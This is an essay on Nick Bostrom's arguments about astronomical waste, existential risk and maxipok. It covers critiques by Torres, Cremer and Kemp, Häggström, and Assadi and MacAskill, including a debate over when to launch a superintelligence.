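# Critiques of Nick Bostrom's longtermism and his framing of existential risk

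## Bostrom's argument: astronomical waste, existential risk and maxipok

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism as, roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger version, strong longtermism, which Thornley summarizes in *Summary* as the view that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the far future. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made much of the case in papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013. Bostrom argued that the future could hold so many worthwhile lives that impartial altruists should care above all about keeping that future possible. Since 2021, Émile P. Torres, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, and Timnit Gebru together with Torres, have attacked the argument's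 ethics, its definition of catastrophe and its intellectual ancestry.

Bostrom was born in Sweden and has a background in physics, computational neuroscience, logic and philosophy. According to the biography on his website, *Media resources and contact information*, he was a professor at Oxford and directed its Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. He now directs research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded. Many readers know him for *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the future of AI.

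### The cost of delay, and why safety comes first

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) points out that suns are heating empty space with energy that an advanced civilization could have used to sustain people living good lives. Astronomical waste is the loss of those lives while the resources of space stay unused, and he estimates its size.

He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and puts the number of its stars at about 10¹³. The futurist Robert Bradbury had estimated that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A typical estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. If a computer can run a mind whose experiences are like ours, the rest is multiplication and division:

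10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind = 10³⁸ minds

About 10³⁸ minds could run at the same time. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in colonizing the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, Bostrom gives a second figure. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and more than 10¹³ potential lives would still be lost with each second of delay. He also mentions a much higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilization could use all the lost energy, which no known technology comes close to doing. The exact numbers don't matter to him so long as they are huge.

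Bostrom relies on some ethical premises to treat lost lives as lost value. He assumes that the lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because most people think this of ordinary lives now. He also assumes that one person's welfare counts no less because many other people are happy, and that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs. Someone who accepts these premises can also value friendship, character or beauty as well as pleasure, so Bostrom does not limit the worry about waste to utilitarians. He also allows that a moderate discount on future goods need not change the result.

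Colonizing space a single second sooner would add some 10²⁹ lives, a benefit few charities could match. Bostrom nonetheless argues against haste, because humanity might never colonize space at all, and those future lives would be lost that way too.

Bostrom compares the two losses by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. As a simplified example, if the supercluster's resources would support life at a steady rate for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would forfeit one hundredth of the total. Raising the probability of eventual colonization by one percentage point would gain the same amount. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The delays that people can realistically cause or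 prevent last years or decades. In the simplified example, a ten-year delay would forfeit one part in a hundred million of the total, so even a tiny improvement in safety would justify it.

Bostrom concludes that "for standard utilitarians", reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". By standard utilitarians he means total utilitarians, who hold that we should maximize the sum of well-being, counting lives we could create equally with existing lives. Someone who instead thinks that a person who never exists has lost nothing will not see 10³⁸ missing lives as a loss.

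That second position is a person-affecting view, on which our obligations are to people who exist or will exist anyway. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy the resources of space, Bostrom calculates, sudden extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion lives (the world's population when he wrote). He places that loss in the same broad range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, which makes existential risk very important but not dominant. But he then argues that we should allow at least a 1% chance that life extension or some other breakthrough will come in time for some people alive today. Even a 1% chance of living for perhaps billions of subjective years could have enormous expected value. This makes catastrophe much worse for existing people, but it also makes delay worse, since they may die of old age while they wait. A person-affecting utilitarian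 therefore has to trade safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety when the two conflict.

Bostrom (2026) has since put numbers on that trade-off for AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He supposes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If *x* is the probability that launching the system kills everyone, an immediate launch lengthens expected life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Once he lets safety improve with time, waiting often makes sense, though usually for a few years at most. He considers only existing people and leaves the impersonal perspective, which also includes possible future generations, for later work. In a note he repeats his 2003 result that even very long delays can be best from that perspective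 if they lower existential risk.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The concept of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), published a year before *Astronomical Waste*. It defines an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) rewords both halves of the definition. The extinction must now be "premature", and the potential destroyed must be for *desirable* development. An existential catastrophe, the event that such a risk threatens, need not kill anyone, and critics dispute whether a definition this broad can avoid assuming one view of a good future.

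Bostrom's definition is deliberately broad. He sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect), severity (how badly) and probability. Existential risks stand out because they affect nearly all future generations and do crushing damage to them. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between the first two. He saw it between the second and third, because only total destruction also ends all the history that might have followed. Bostrom adds that a civilization can survive and still lose most of that future history.

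He measures the loss against technological maturity: capabilities that give close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilization could presumably send self-replicating probes to colonize space, redesign human biology, and build conscious minds in computers. It need not do any of these things so long as it easily could. The 2013 paper has four classes of existential risk:

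- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse for good, level off, or collapse and recover over and over.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In one of Bostrom's examples machines replace people and turn out not to be conscious, so that a very rich world has nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. In other cases a good start decays, perhaps because rival factions can no longer unite.
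- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and permanently loses them later. Hostile extraterrestrials might be the main danger. Bostrom thinks we can do little about this class now, beyond avoiding the other three.

It follows that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it levelled off at a comfortable standard of living and stayed there until the sun made Earth uninhabitable, however content people were. Bostrom counts extinction as a success, rather than an existential catastrophe, if humanity has already realized a good part of its potential.

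The 2002 paper also has four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people live on but never develop into posthumanity, meaning a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives. In a "shriek", a posthuman world realizes only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable, and in a "whimper", a posthuman civilization slowly loses nearly everything we value. Bostrom later replaced posthumanity with technological maturity as the standard, but the two are closely related. In 2013 he still defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than as the species *Homo sapiens*, and he suggests that permanently closing off any transformation of human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe.

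Bostrom acknowledges that calling a mature civilization flawed or ruined requires a value judgment, whereas whether humanity has died out or stagnated is purely a question of fact.

### Tiny probabilities, enormous numbers

The 2013 paper also recalculates the figures, and this time Bostrom states the assumptions behind them: a life usually has significant positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. He offers these as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and does not try to settle whether they are true.

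The smallest estimate leaves out space travel and digital minds altogether. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Now reduce existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The expected gain is a hundred million lives, from a change in probability far too small for anyone to detect.

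Space makes the numbers much larger. Bostrom puts the biological life that the accessible universe could support at 10³⁴ years or more. For minds running on computers his lower bound is 10⁵⁴ subjective years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Suppose we give that last figure only a 1% chance of being right, and reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

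10⁵² lives × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom's printed answer of a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, is a slip that understates his case by a factor of ten billion.

Bostrom infers that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than any ordinary good, including saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that if someone did save a billion people, the effect on existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit. Critics dispute whether numbers of this kind should carry such moral weight. Bostrom himself warns in a note that moral theories that add up value in this way face unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances, but he leaves those problems aside.

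His totals also describe how many people *could* live, not how many we should expect. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, makes this point about the later estimates in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom estimates at least 10³⁵ biological lives, or 10⁵⁸ if digital people count. For a humanity that never leaves Earth, Newberry expects at least 10¹⁴ lives, based on 11 billion per century for a million years. At that figure, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a million lives instead of a hundred million. Including space settlement and digital minds raises Newberry's estimate to about 10³⁰ expected lives, which is far below Bostrom's upper figures but still more than enough for an argument of the same form.

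This arithmetic doesn't require existential risk to be high, though Bostrom thinks it is. In 2002 he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. In 2013 he reported that people who had studied the question typically gave 10 to 20% for this century, and stressed that these estimates depend heavily on subjective judgment. He attributes most of the danger to human activity, because humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology or machine intelligence.

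### Maxipok

As practical advice, Bostrom proposes maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok and stated it in 2002 and again, nearly unchanged, in 2013.

Bostrom hedges maxipok in several ways. The 2002 version is a rule for "moral action". In 2013 he narrows this to *impersonal* moral action, taken out of concern for humanity as a whole, which leaves aside what we might owe to our children or friends. Even then, he calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, since there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He means it to help set priorities, because he thinks impartial altruism is scarce and people waste much of it on projects that feel good but achieve little.

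Maxipok also differs from maximin, the better-known principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never eliminate existential risk entirely, because a vacuum collapse that began in a distant galaxy could reach us at any moment. Under maximin, we should therefore do whatever is best on the assumption that the end is near, which Bostrom points out would mean partying.

Bostrom thinks non-utilitarians also have reason to prevent existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams describes the human future as a vast shared project that deserves our loyalty, and Bostrom notes that a catastrophe would end or cripple it. He adds that we may also have duties to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that if we are unsure what is ultimately valuable, we have reason to keep our options open until we understand it better. He accepts that the priority existential risk should get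 may vary substantially between moral theories. He also denies that an existential catastrophe is bad by definition, since one catastrophe could forestall another that would have been worse.

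## Does a vast future outweigh the people alive now?

Torres defended longtermism in a book before turning against it. In 2021 they attacked it in a short book and two magazine essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs and *Against longtermism* in Aeon. In Aeon, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres mainly criticizes Bostrom, but also Greaves, MacAskill and two other philosophers who made similar arguments, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead.

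In outline, Torres's argument runs like this:

1. Longtermists give a person who could come into existence the same weight as a person already alive.
2. The future could contain an enormous number of such people.
3. A tiny reduction in existential risk therefore has more expected value than saving billions of people today.
4. Poverty, and climate change that stops short of a runaway greenhouse effect, hardly matter by comparison.
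5. People who believe this have an excuse for ignoring atrocities, and perhaps for committing them.

Torres rejects the first step. They also think the last two are appalling enough to count against any theory that leads to them.

### The two buttons

Greaves and MacAskill calculated in 2021 that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, reducing the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres imagines them facing two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that very slightly raises the probability that the 10¹⁴ unborn people will exist. Torres says Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin, and Torres hopes the reader would not.

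The second button also helps people alive now, because extinction would kill them. With eight billion people alive, reducing the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸ saves 80 of them in expectation. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore value the first button more than 12,000 times as much as the second. A total utilitarian sees almost no difference between the two, only because they also count people not yet born.

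Torres thinks a vast future does not outweigh the people alive now, because a person who never exists cannot starve, grieve or regret anything, so nobody has suffered a loss. In a rejoinder to defenders of longtermism, Torres changes the trolley problem. One person stands on the side track. The main track is empty, but if the trolley stays on it, five people who might have existed never will. Torres says that Beckstead would apparently divert the trolley and kill the one. Total utilitarianism requires this if the five lives would be good enough and nothing else is at stake, but longtermism alone does not, since a longtermist can believe it is wrong to kill someone even to produce more good.

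Other cases seem to support the opposite view. Suppose everyone alive discovered that they were sterile. Many would be miserable. Defenders of longtermism think there would be a loss beyond this misery, because nobody would be around later to hear music or laugh at a joke, but Torres disagrees.

Person-affecting views face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two a hotter world would contain different people from a cooler one. If those people have lives worth living, high emissions did not make them worse off, because without those emissions they would never have existed. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to merely possible people struggles to explain why the emissions were wrong. Torres acknowledges that person-affecting views face problems but does not solve this one in the essays, which matters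 for a critic so concerned about the climate.

Torres has since raised the subject in bioethics with *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?* (2025). Vilaça responded in the same journal with *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026).

### The quotations in context

Much of Torres's case rests on things longtermists have written, and some of these passages look different in context.

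The phrase "mere ripples", which Torres used in the title of the short book, comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom writes that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst world wars, plagues and earthquakes are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He is arguing that people are bad at thinking about existential risk because humanity learned to handle danger by trial and error, from disasters it could survive. He calls these events tragic for the people they struck. But he also says that they did not significantly change the total amount of human suffering or happiness, which is the kind of accounting Torres objects to.

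In *The Future of Humanity*, a later paper, Bostrom calls a recoverable collapse of civilization "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quotes this but leaves out the next sentence, which suggests that perhaps we should simply regard both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Torres has replied that this remark plays no role in Bostrom's thinking, whereas existential risk and maxipok play a large one. That is a fair point about Bostrom's priorities, but the omission still makes him sound more callous than he was.

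In the 2013 paper, Bostrom complains about altruists who "fritter" resources away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", but he does not name any projects. The philosopher Peter Singer took him to mean donations to the global poor, among other things, and called the language harsh; Torres agrees. Their reading is reasonable, because Bostrom goes on to say that we would do well to focus on existential safety if it does many orders of magnitude more good than the alternatives, and he has just spent several pages arguing that it does.

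In his 2013 doctoral dissertation, Beckstead argues that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Torres quotes the passage at length and says it means we should care more about people in rich countries. Torres also says it supports white supremacy in the sense some legal scholars use, which includes systems that maintain white advantage without anyone intending it.

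Beckstead is comparing side effects, however, and says that by ordinary humanitarian standards the two lives are about equally important. Other things are also far from equal, since it usually costs much less to save a life in a poor country, and Beckstead was himself donating to global poverty charities when he wrote the dissertation. Torres replies that a theory that gives the wrong answer in principle is a bad theory, even if the facts happen to make its answer right in practice. This version of the objection is better, because if the far future matters overwhelmingly, then the importance of saving someone today depends mostly on what that person will contribute to it. Many people will find that repugnant whether it favors saving lives in rich countries or in poor ones.

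### Climate change and atrocity

Torres opens the Current Affairs essay with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. Tallinn had said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines. Bostrom wrote that moderate warming would do huge harm in absolute terms, but that other influences on economic growth would far outweigh its economic effects, since world output had grown by some 3,700% over the twentieth century. Torres thinks this is little comfort to the 18 million people in Bangladesh whom rising seas and other effects may displace by 2050.

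A disaster can be terrible without being existential, and longtermists who deny that climate change is an existential risk often support action against it. Many also say they are deciding where the next dollar will do the most good, and that climate change already gets far more money than engineered pandemics or AI safety. That is a sensible answer for a donor, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on current funding, because on his figures existential risk would come first even if nobody were working on climate change.

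Bostrom's calculation compares saving lives with reducing existential risk. Torres says that on this reasoning it would be right to sacrifice billions of living people for a tiny reduction in that risk. This follows only if killing people is no worse than failing to save them. Some utilitarians believe that, but it is not one of the assumptions behind Bostrom's numbers.

Someone powerful could still do the arithmetic and forget the constraint. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is otherwise sympathetic to longtermism, raised this possibility in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. He gave the example of a leader who destroys Germany with nuclear weapons because one person there might be able to end humanity. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he recalls his unease that politicians might take Bostrom's figures literally. Torres uses the example well, and it is evidence of what a crude version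 of the argument could permit, but neither Häggström nor Torres offers a case in which a longtermist did such a thing.

### Was Bostrom only working out a theory?

Torres quotes Bostrom's line about "priority number one, two, three, and four" without its opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Defenders add that Bostrom isn't a utilitarian. Torres answers that they are criticizing the view Bostrom set out, whether or not he holds it.

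Bostrom has defended himself along similar lines. In an online exchange in 2026, he said that his papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013 mostly explore what follows from an impersonal perspective. He added that it is worth working out the consequences of positions with a distinguished pedigree, and that academic philosophers do this all the time.

This describes the 2003 paper well but fits the 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, less well. Bostrom published the later paper in a policy journal, offered maxipok as practical, if hedged, guidance, and gave people who reject utilitarianism reasons to care about existential risk too. Those reasons, such as loyalty to a shared human project or duties to our ancestors, may show that extinction would be a terrible loss. But they can't establish the conclusion Torres finds most objectionable, that reducing the probability of extinction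 by 10⁻²⁰ is worth more than a billion lives. To reach that conclusion, Bostrom has to add up possible lives and multiply by small probabilities.

Some defenders concede much of this about Bostrom but say that later longtermists argue differently. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord appeals to several moral traditions and puts existential risk this century at one in six, so his case doesn't depend on minuscule probabilities. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million existing people in expectation, before counting anyone unborn. This defense works less well for Greaves and MacAskill, because the equation behind the two buttons is theirs. They also estimate that, if 10²⁴ people could still come to exist, each $100 spent on making superintelligence safe does as much good as saving a trillion lives, though they later consider what happens when they relax their utilitarian assumptions.

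Defenders also accuse Torres of confusing longtermism with techno-utopianism, since Torres describes "our potential" as a future of simulated posthumans spread across the universe. Many longtermists don't want that future, and the argument doesn't depend on it, because both Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives and the 10¹⁴ in the button example could be lived on Earth.

Even someone who accepts every moral premise can doubt how large the future will be. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) points out that the risk of extinction would have to be no more than about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the billion years behind Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. Many longtermists put the risk at 15 to 20% for this century. The usual answer is that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay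 there. If so, surviving the present danger could secure an enormous future.

### If only existing people count

Bostrom's calculations for existing people suggest that accepting Torres's view of possible people leads to a less cautious ethics, though a reader might expect a more cautious one.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting also means losing lives. His tolerance for high risk does not depend entirely on the assumption that people could live for 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average person's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, an immediate launch would still lengthen expected life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below a third, since (1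 − 1/3) × 60 = 40. Discounting future years favors waiting longer, while a better quality of life after the launch usually favors launching sooner. For many settings of the model, Bostrom recommends building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Häggström finds this reckless. Bostrom counts the well-being of people alive today but leaves out much of what they care about, including what happens to later generations. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never discusses consent, and proposes that nobody should launch a superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. The surgery comparison is weak on consent because whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone, not only for themselves as a patient does.

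Häggström also calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause. If readers are horrified, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what the person-affecting view implies. The accusation is harsh, given how plainly Bostrom states the restriction. His paper still creates a problem for Torres, because on a person-affecting view the only loss from extinction is the few decades that most living people have left. Anyone who opposes the gamble on person-affecting grounds needs another reason, such as consent or the wishes of living people for their descendants.

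### Maxipok from inside longtermism

MacAskill, whose position is much closer to Bostrom's, has also criticized him. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Assadi and MacAskill (2026) accept that the long-term future has overwhelming importance, so their argument doesn't make poverty a higher priority. But they reject maxipok because they think that, as well as reducing existential risk, we can improve the future that humanity will have if it survives.

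They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. *P*₀ and *K*₀ are the values if we do nothing useful, and *P*₁ and *K*₁ the values if we act. Counting a catastrophe as worth zero,

change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the odds of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe occurs.

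In their main example, terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1% to 0%, but the new government locks in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which makes the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. With the original future worth 1, the sum is

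(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Suppose terrorists pose a 1% risk to humanity's survival this century, and forming a government would remove that risk but permanently reduce the future's value by 5%. Forming it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Maxipok still favors forming the government, because survival becomes more likely and a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe. Yet any permanent loss above 1% would outweigh the benefit. The example leaves out danger after this century. If terrorists would pose the same 1% risk in every later century and the government would remove that too, forming it could easily be worth the 5% loss.

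Such examples would not count against Maxipok if Dichotomy were true. Dichotomy is Assadi and MacAskill's name for the claim that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can produce one in between. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely outcomes divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time.

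Assadi and MacAskill doubt it, because an immortal dictator, for example, might learn what is morally best and not care. They also consider the idea that value has an upper limit, so that any decent future comes close to it. But suffering seems to have no matching limit, so bad futures could still vary widely in value. Another possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a civilization either finds it or achieves very little. They take no position on this, but point out that different groups might control different parts of space. If half of them used their share in the best way, the future would have about half its possible value.

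Maxipok could also be defended if only catastrophes had lasting effects. But Assadi and MacAskill think values or institutions are at least as likely to become effectively permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. This could happen if advanced AI enforced a constitution indefinitely, or if the first settlers of distant star systems could always defend them. They therefore think altruists should work on questions such as who holds power when that happens, what rights digital minds have, and whether we can postpone irreversible decisions.

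A defender can reply that Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb "at best". A rule of thumb can give the wrong answer in some cases and still be the best one available, so it should be judged by how often it helps compared with the alternatives. Assadi and MacAskill test a much stricter principle, that any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. The world-government case is a good reason not to apply maxipok mechanically, but it doesn't show that people would do better by trying to improve the values of the far future directly. Rival governments would find it much easier to agree that they don't want the world to end than to agree on which values to make permanent.

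## Who decides what humanity's potential is?

Governments that agree the world should not end could still disagree about which futures would be disasters even if humanity survived. Bostrom's definition partly answers that question by counting a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that a small group of researchers should not decide the question for everyone else.

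Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Unlike Torres, they call themselves longtermists, and they welcome research on human extinction. But they think the field relies on contestable values and crude methods, and that its advice could make the world more dangerous. They later published the argument as a book chapter, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

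### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp argue that transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism have shaped the study of existential risk since Bostrom's first papers. They call the combination the techno-utopian approach. Transhumanists hope that technology will give our descendants far longer and better lives than ours. Total utilitarians want as many of these happy descendants as possible, and strong longtermists put securing their future ahead of almost anything we could do for people today. Gebru and Torres later put transhumanism and longtermism, but not total utilitarianism, on the longer list they call TESCREAL.

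Not every author accepts all of this, so Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, a model that picks out the essential features of something that varies in reality. They compare it to capitalism, which we can discuss in general although no two capitalist countries are alike. To show the approach's influence, they report that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 combined citations by May 2021, while a paper proposing a different framework had 24. They admit the comparison is imperfect, and the rival paper had been out for only about three years.

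An ideal type makes it easy to blame an author for a belief they don't hold. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves. They describe the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian, and trace the second to longtermism and effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Cremer and Kemp put much of both waves under one label. Cremer accepts that longtermism need not be techno-utopian in theory, but says most longtermists are techno-utopians in practice.

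### Is a contented billion years a catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear war that soon kills everyone in the same category as a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. They expect many people to reject the idea that the two are morally equivalent.

The critics are right that this scenario counts as an existential catastrophe for Bostrom, since humanity would have stagnated permanently. He writes that stagnation and his other non-extinction classes are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. But he doesn't say that every existential catastrophe is equally bad, and badness is not part of his definition. He allows that some extinctions might be relatively benign according to some theories of value.

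Bostrom's own figures show how he could rank the two futures. The 10¹⁶ lives he thinks possible on Earth alone are much better than none, but they are a tiny fraction of the 10⁵² he thinks computers could support:

10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁵² = 10⁻³⁶

A total utilitarian who trusted the larger number would strongly prefer the contented billion years to extinction, but would still consider that future a loss of nearly all possible value. Maxipok gives no reason to prefer either outcome, because neither is "OK".

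Cremer and Kemp go too far when they say merely failing to spread beyond Earth is an existential risk on this definition. A mature civilization that could colonize space but chose to stay on Earth would not have stagnated. Bostrom might still call its future a flawed realization, because he wants humanity on a path to gather most of the resources it can reach in the universe and use them almost as well as possible.

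Whether a civilization has reached maturity may be a question of fact, but Bostrom chose maturity as the standard because advanced technology could produce things of great value, such as astronomical numbers of long, fulfilling lives. Someone who cares more about equality or virtue has no obvious reason to choose the same standard.

### Ord's answer: safety first, then reflection

Ord tries to avoid taking sides. In *The Precipice*, he defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's "longterm potential", without tying that potential to any particular future. According to a review of the book, he wants humanity first to reach "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low. It could then begin a "Long Reflection" to work out what the best kind of future would be. This resembles Bostrom's earlier advice to keep our options open.

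Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't guard a potential we haven't defined. If we learn what counts as an existential catastrophe only during the Long Reflection, how could we know beforehand that we were safe from one?

This objection is stronger in some cases than in others. A student who hasn't chosen a career still knows that a fatal accident would ruin every option. Similarly, Cremer and Kemp concede that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could remove many futures people might reasonably want. But Ord also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and he warns of "desired dystopias" in which people choose to renounce all further technological progress. Whether to renounce it is surely a question for the Long Reflection. A defender might answer that the problem is making the choice permanent, but colonizing the galaxy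 could be hard to reverse too.

Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should find a future without industry abhorrent. A commenter in an online discussion of their paper replied that 48.6% of children could die in such a future. That is a good reply, because people don't need to be transhumanists to care about children dying.

Cremer and Kemp also complain that neutral wording can hide a researcher's values. Bostrom states his commitment to technological maturity openly, so readers can reject it, but readers who see the word "potential" may assume they already share the values behind it. The word is also vague, because Ord does not specify how much potential humanity would have to lose, or how likely the loss would have to be, before a danger counts as an existential risk.

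Other critics doubt that a Long Reflection would go well. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) quotes proposed lengths ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to millions of years. Hanson worries that people would come to see a static world as ideal, and that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress could undermine our ability to make moral progress.

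The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Long reflection* mentions an objection closer to Cremer and Kemp's, that reducing existential risk often conflicts with keeping our moral options open, so we can't simply finish one before starting the other. The world government in Assadi and MacAskill's example illustrates this conflict, because it prevents extinction by locking in more authoritarian control.

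### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp say the techno-utopian approach is probably a fringe view. They acknowledge that this doesn't make it wrong, but think it is risky and undemocratic for a field that speaks for humanity to depend on a fringe view.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence is suggestive at best. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, and not all consequentialists are total utilitarians. But philosophers have no consensus on moral theory, so a low figure for one theory doesn't show that it is unusually unpopular. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of 760 respondents were male. That survey doesn't measure how many people outside the association share its hopes, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows how many do.

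They cite two more direct studies of public views on extinction and future people. Caviola and colleagues found that support for adding people to the world depends on the context. Schubert and colleagues found some overlap between the public's intuitions and the arguments of existential risk researchers, but the results depended heavily on how the questions were framed. These findings make it harder to dismiss the researchers' views as alien to ordinary people, but they don't show a stable public opinion that the researchers could appeal to. They also support Cremer and Kemp's preference for long discussion over quick polls.

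Bostrom thinks even a unanimous choice about humanity's future could be a terrible mistake, and illustrates this with a reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any future it wants. He also finds it plausible that most people would support reducing existential risk after informed deliberation, but offers no evidence for this. Even if he is right, those people might not accept his view of which futures are catastrophes.

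Cremer and Kemp are more convincing when they describe the field itself. Researchers cluster in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and rich donors provide much of the money. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) writes that some senior scholars tried to stop publication of her paper with Kemp because they feared it would offend funders. She says she doesn't know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and MacAskill apologized for what the two had gone through and offered to fund more work of this kind. The replies suggest that these funders did not intend to punish critics, but researchers may still censor themselves.

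Some commenters later objected that Cremer and Kemp had not disclosed Torres's role. Cremer explained that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft before she joined in December 2020, and that she and Kemp parted from Torres because they wanted a very different tone and content. She also admitted that they had worried about how readers would react to Torres's name. This history may explain why some reviewers found the paper hostile, but it doesn't affect whether the paper's arguments are sound.

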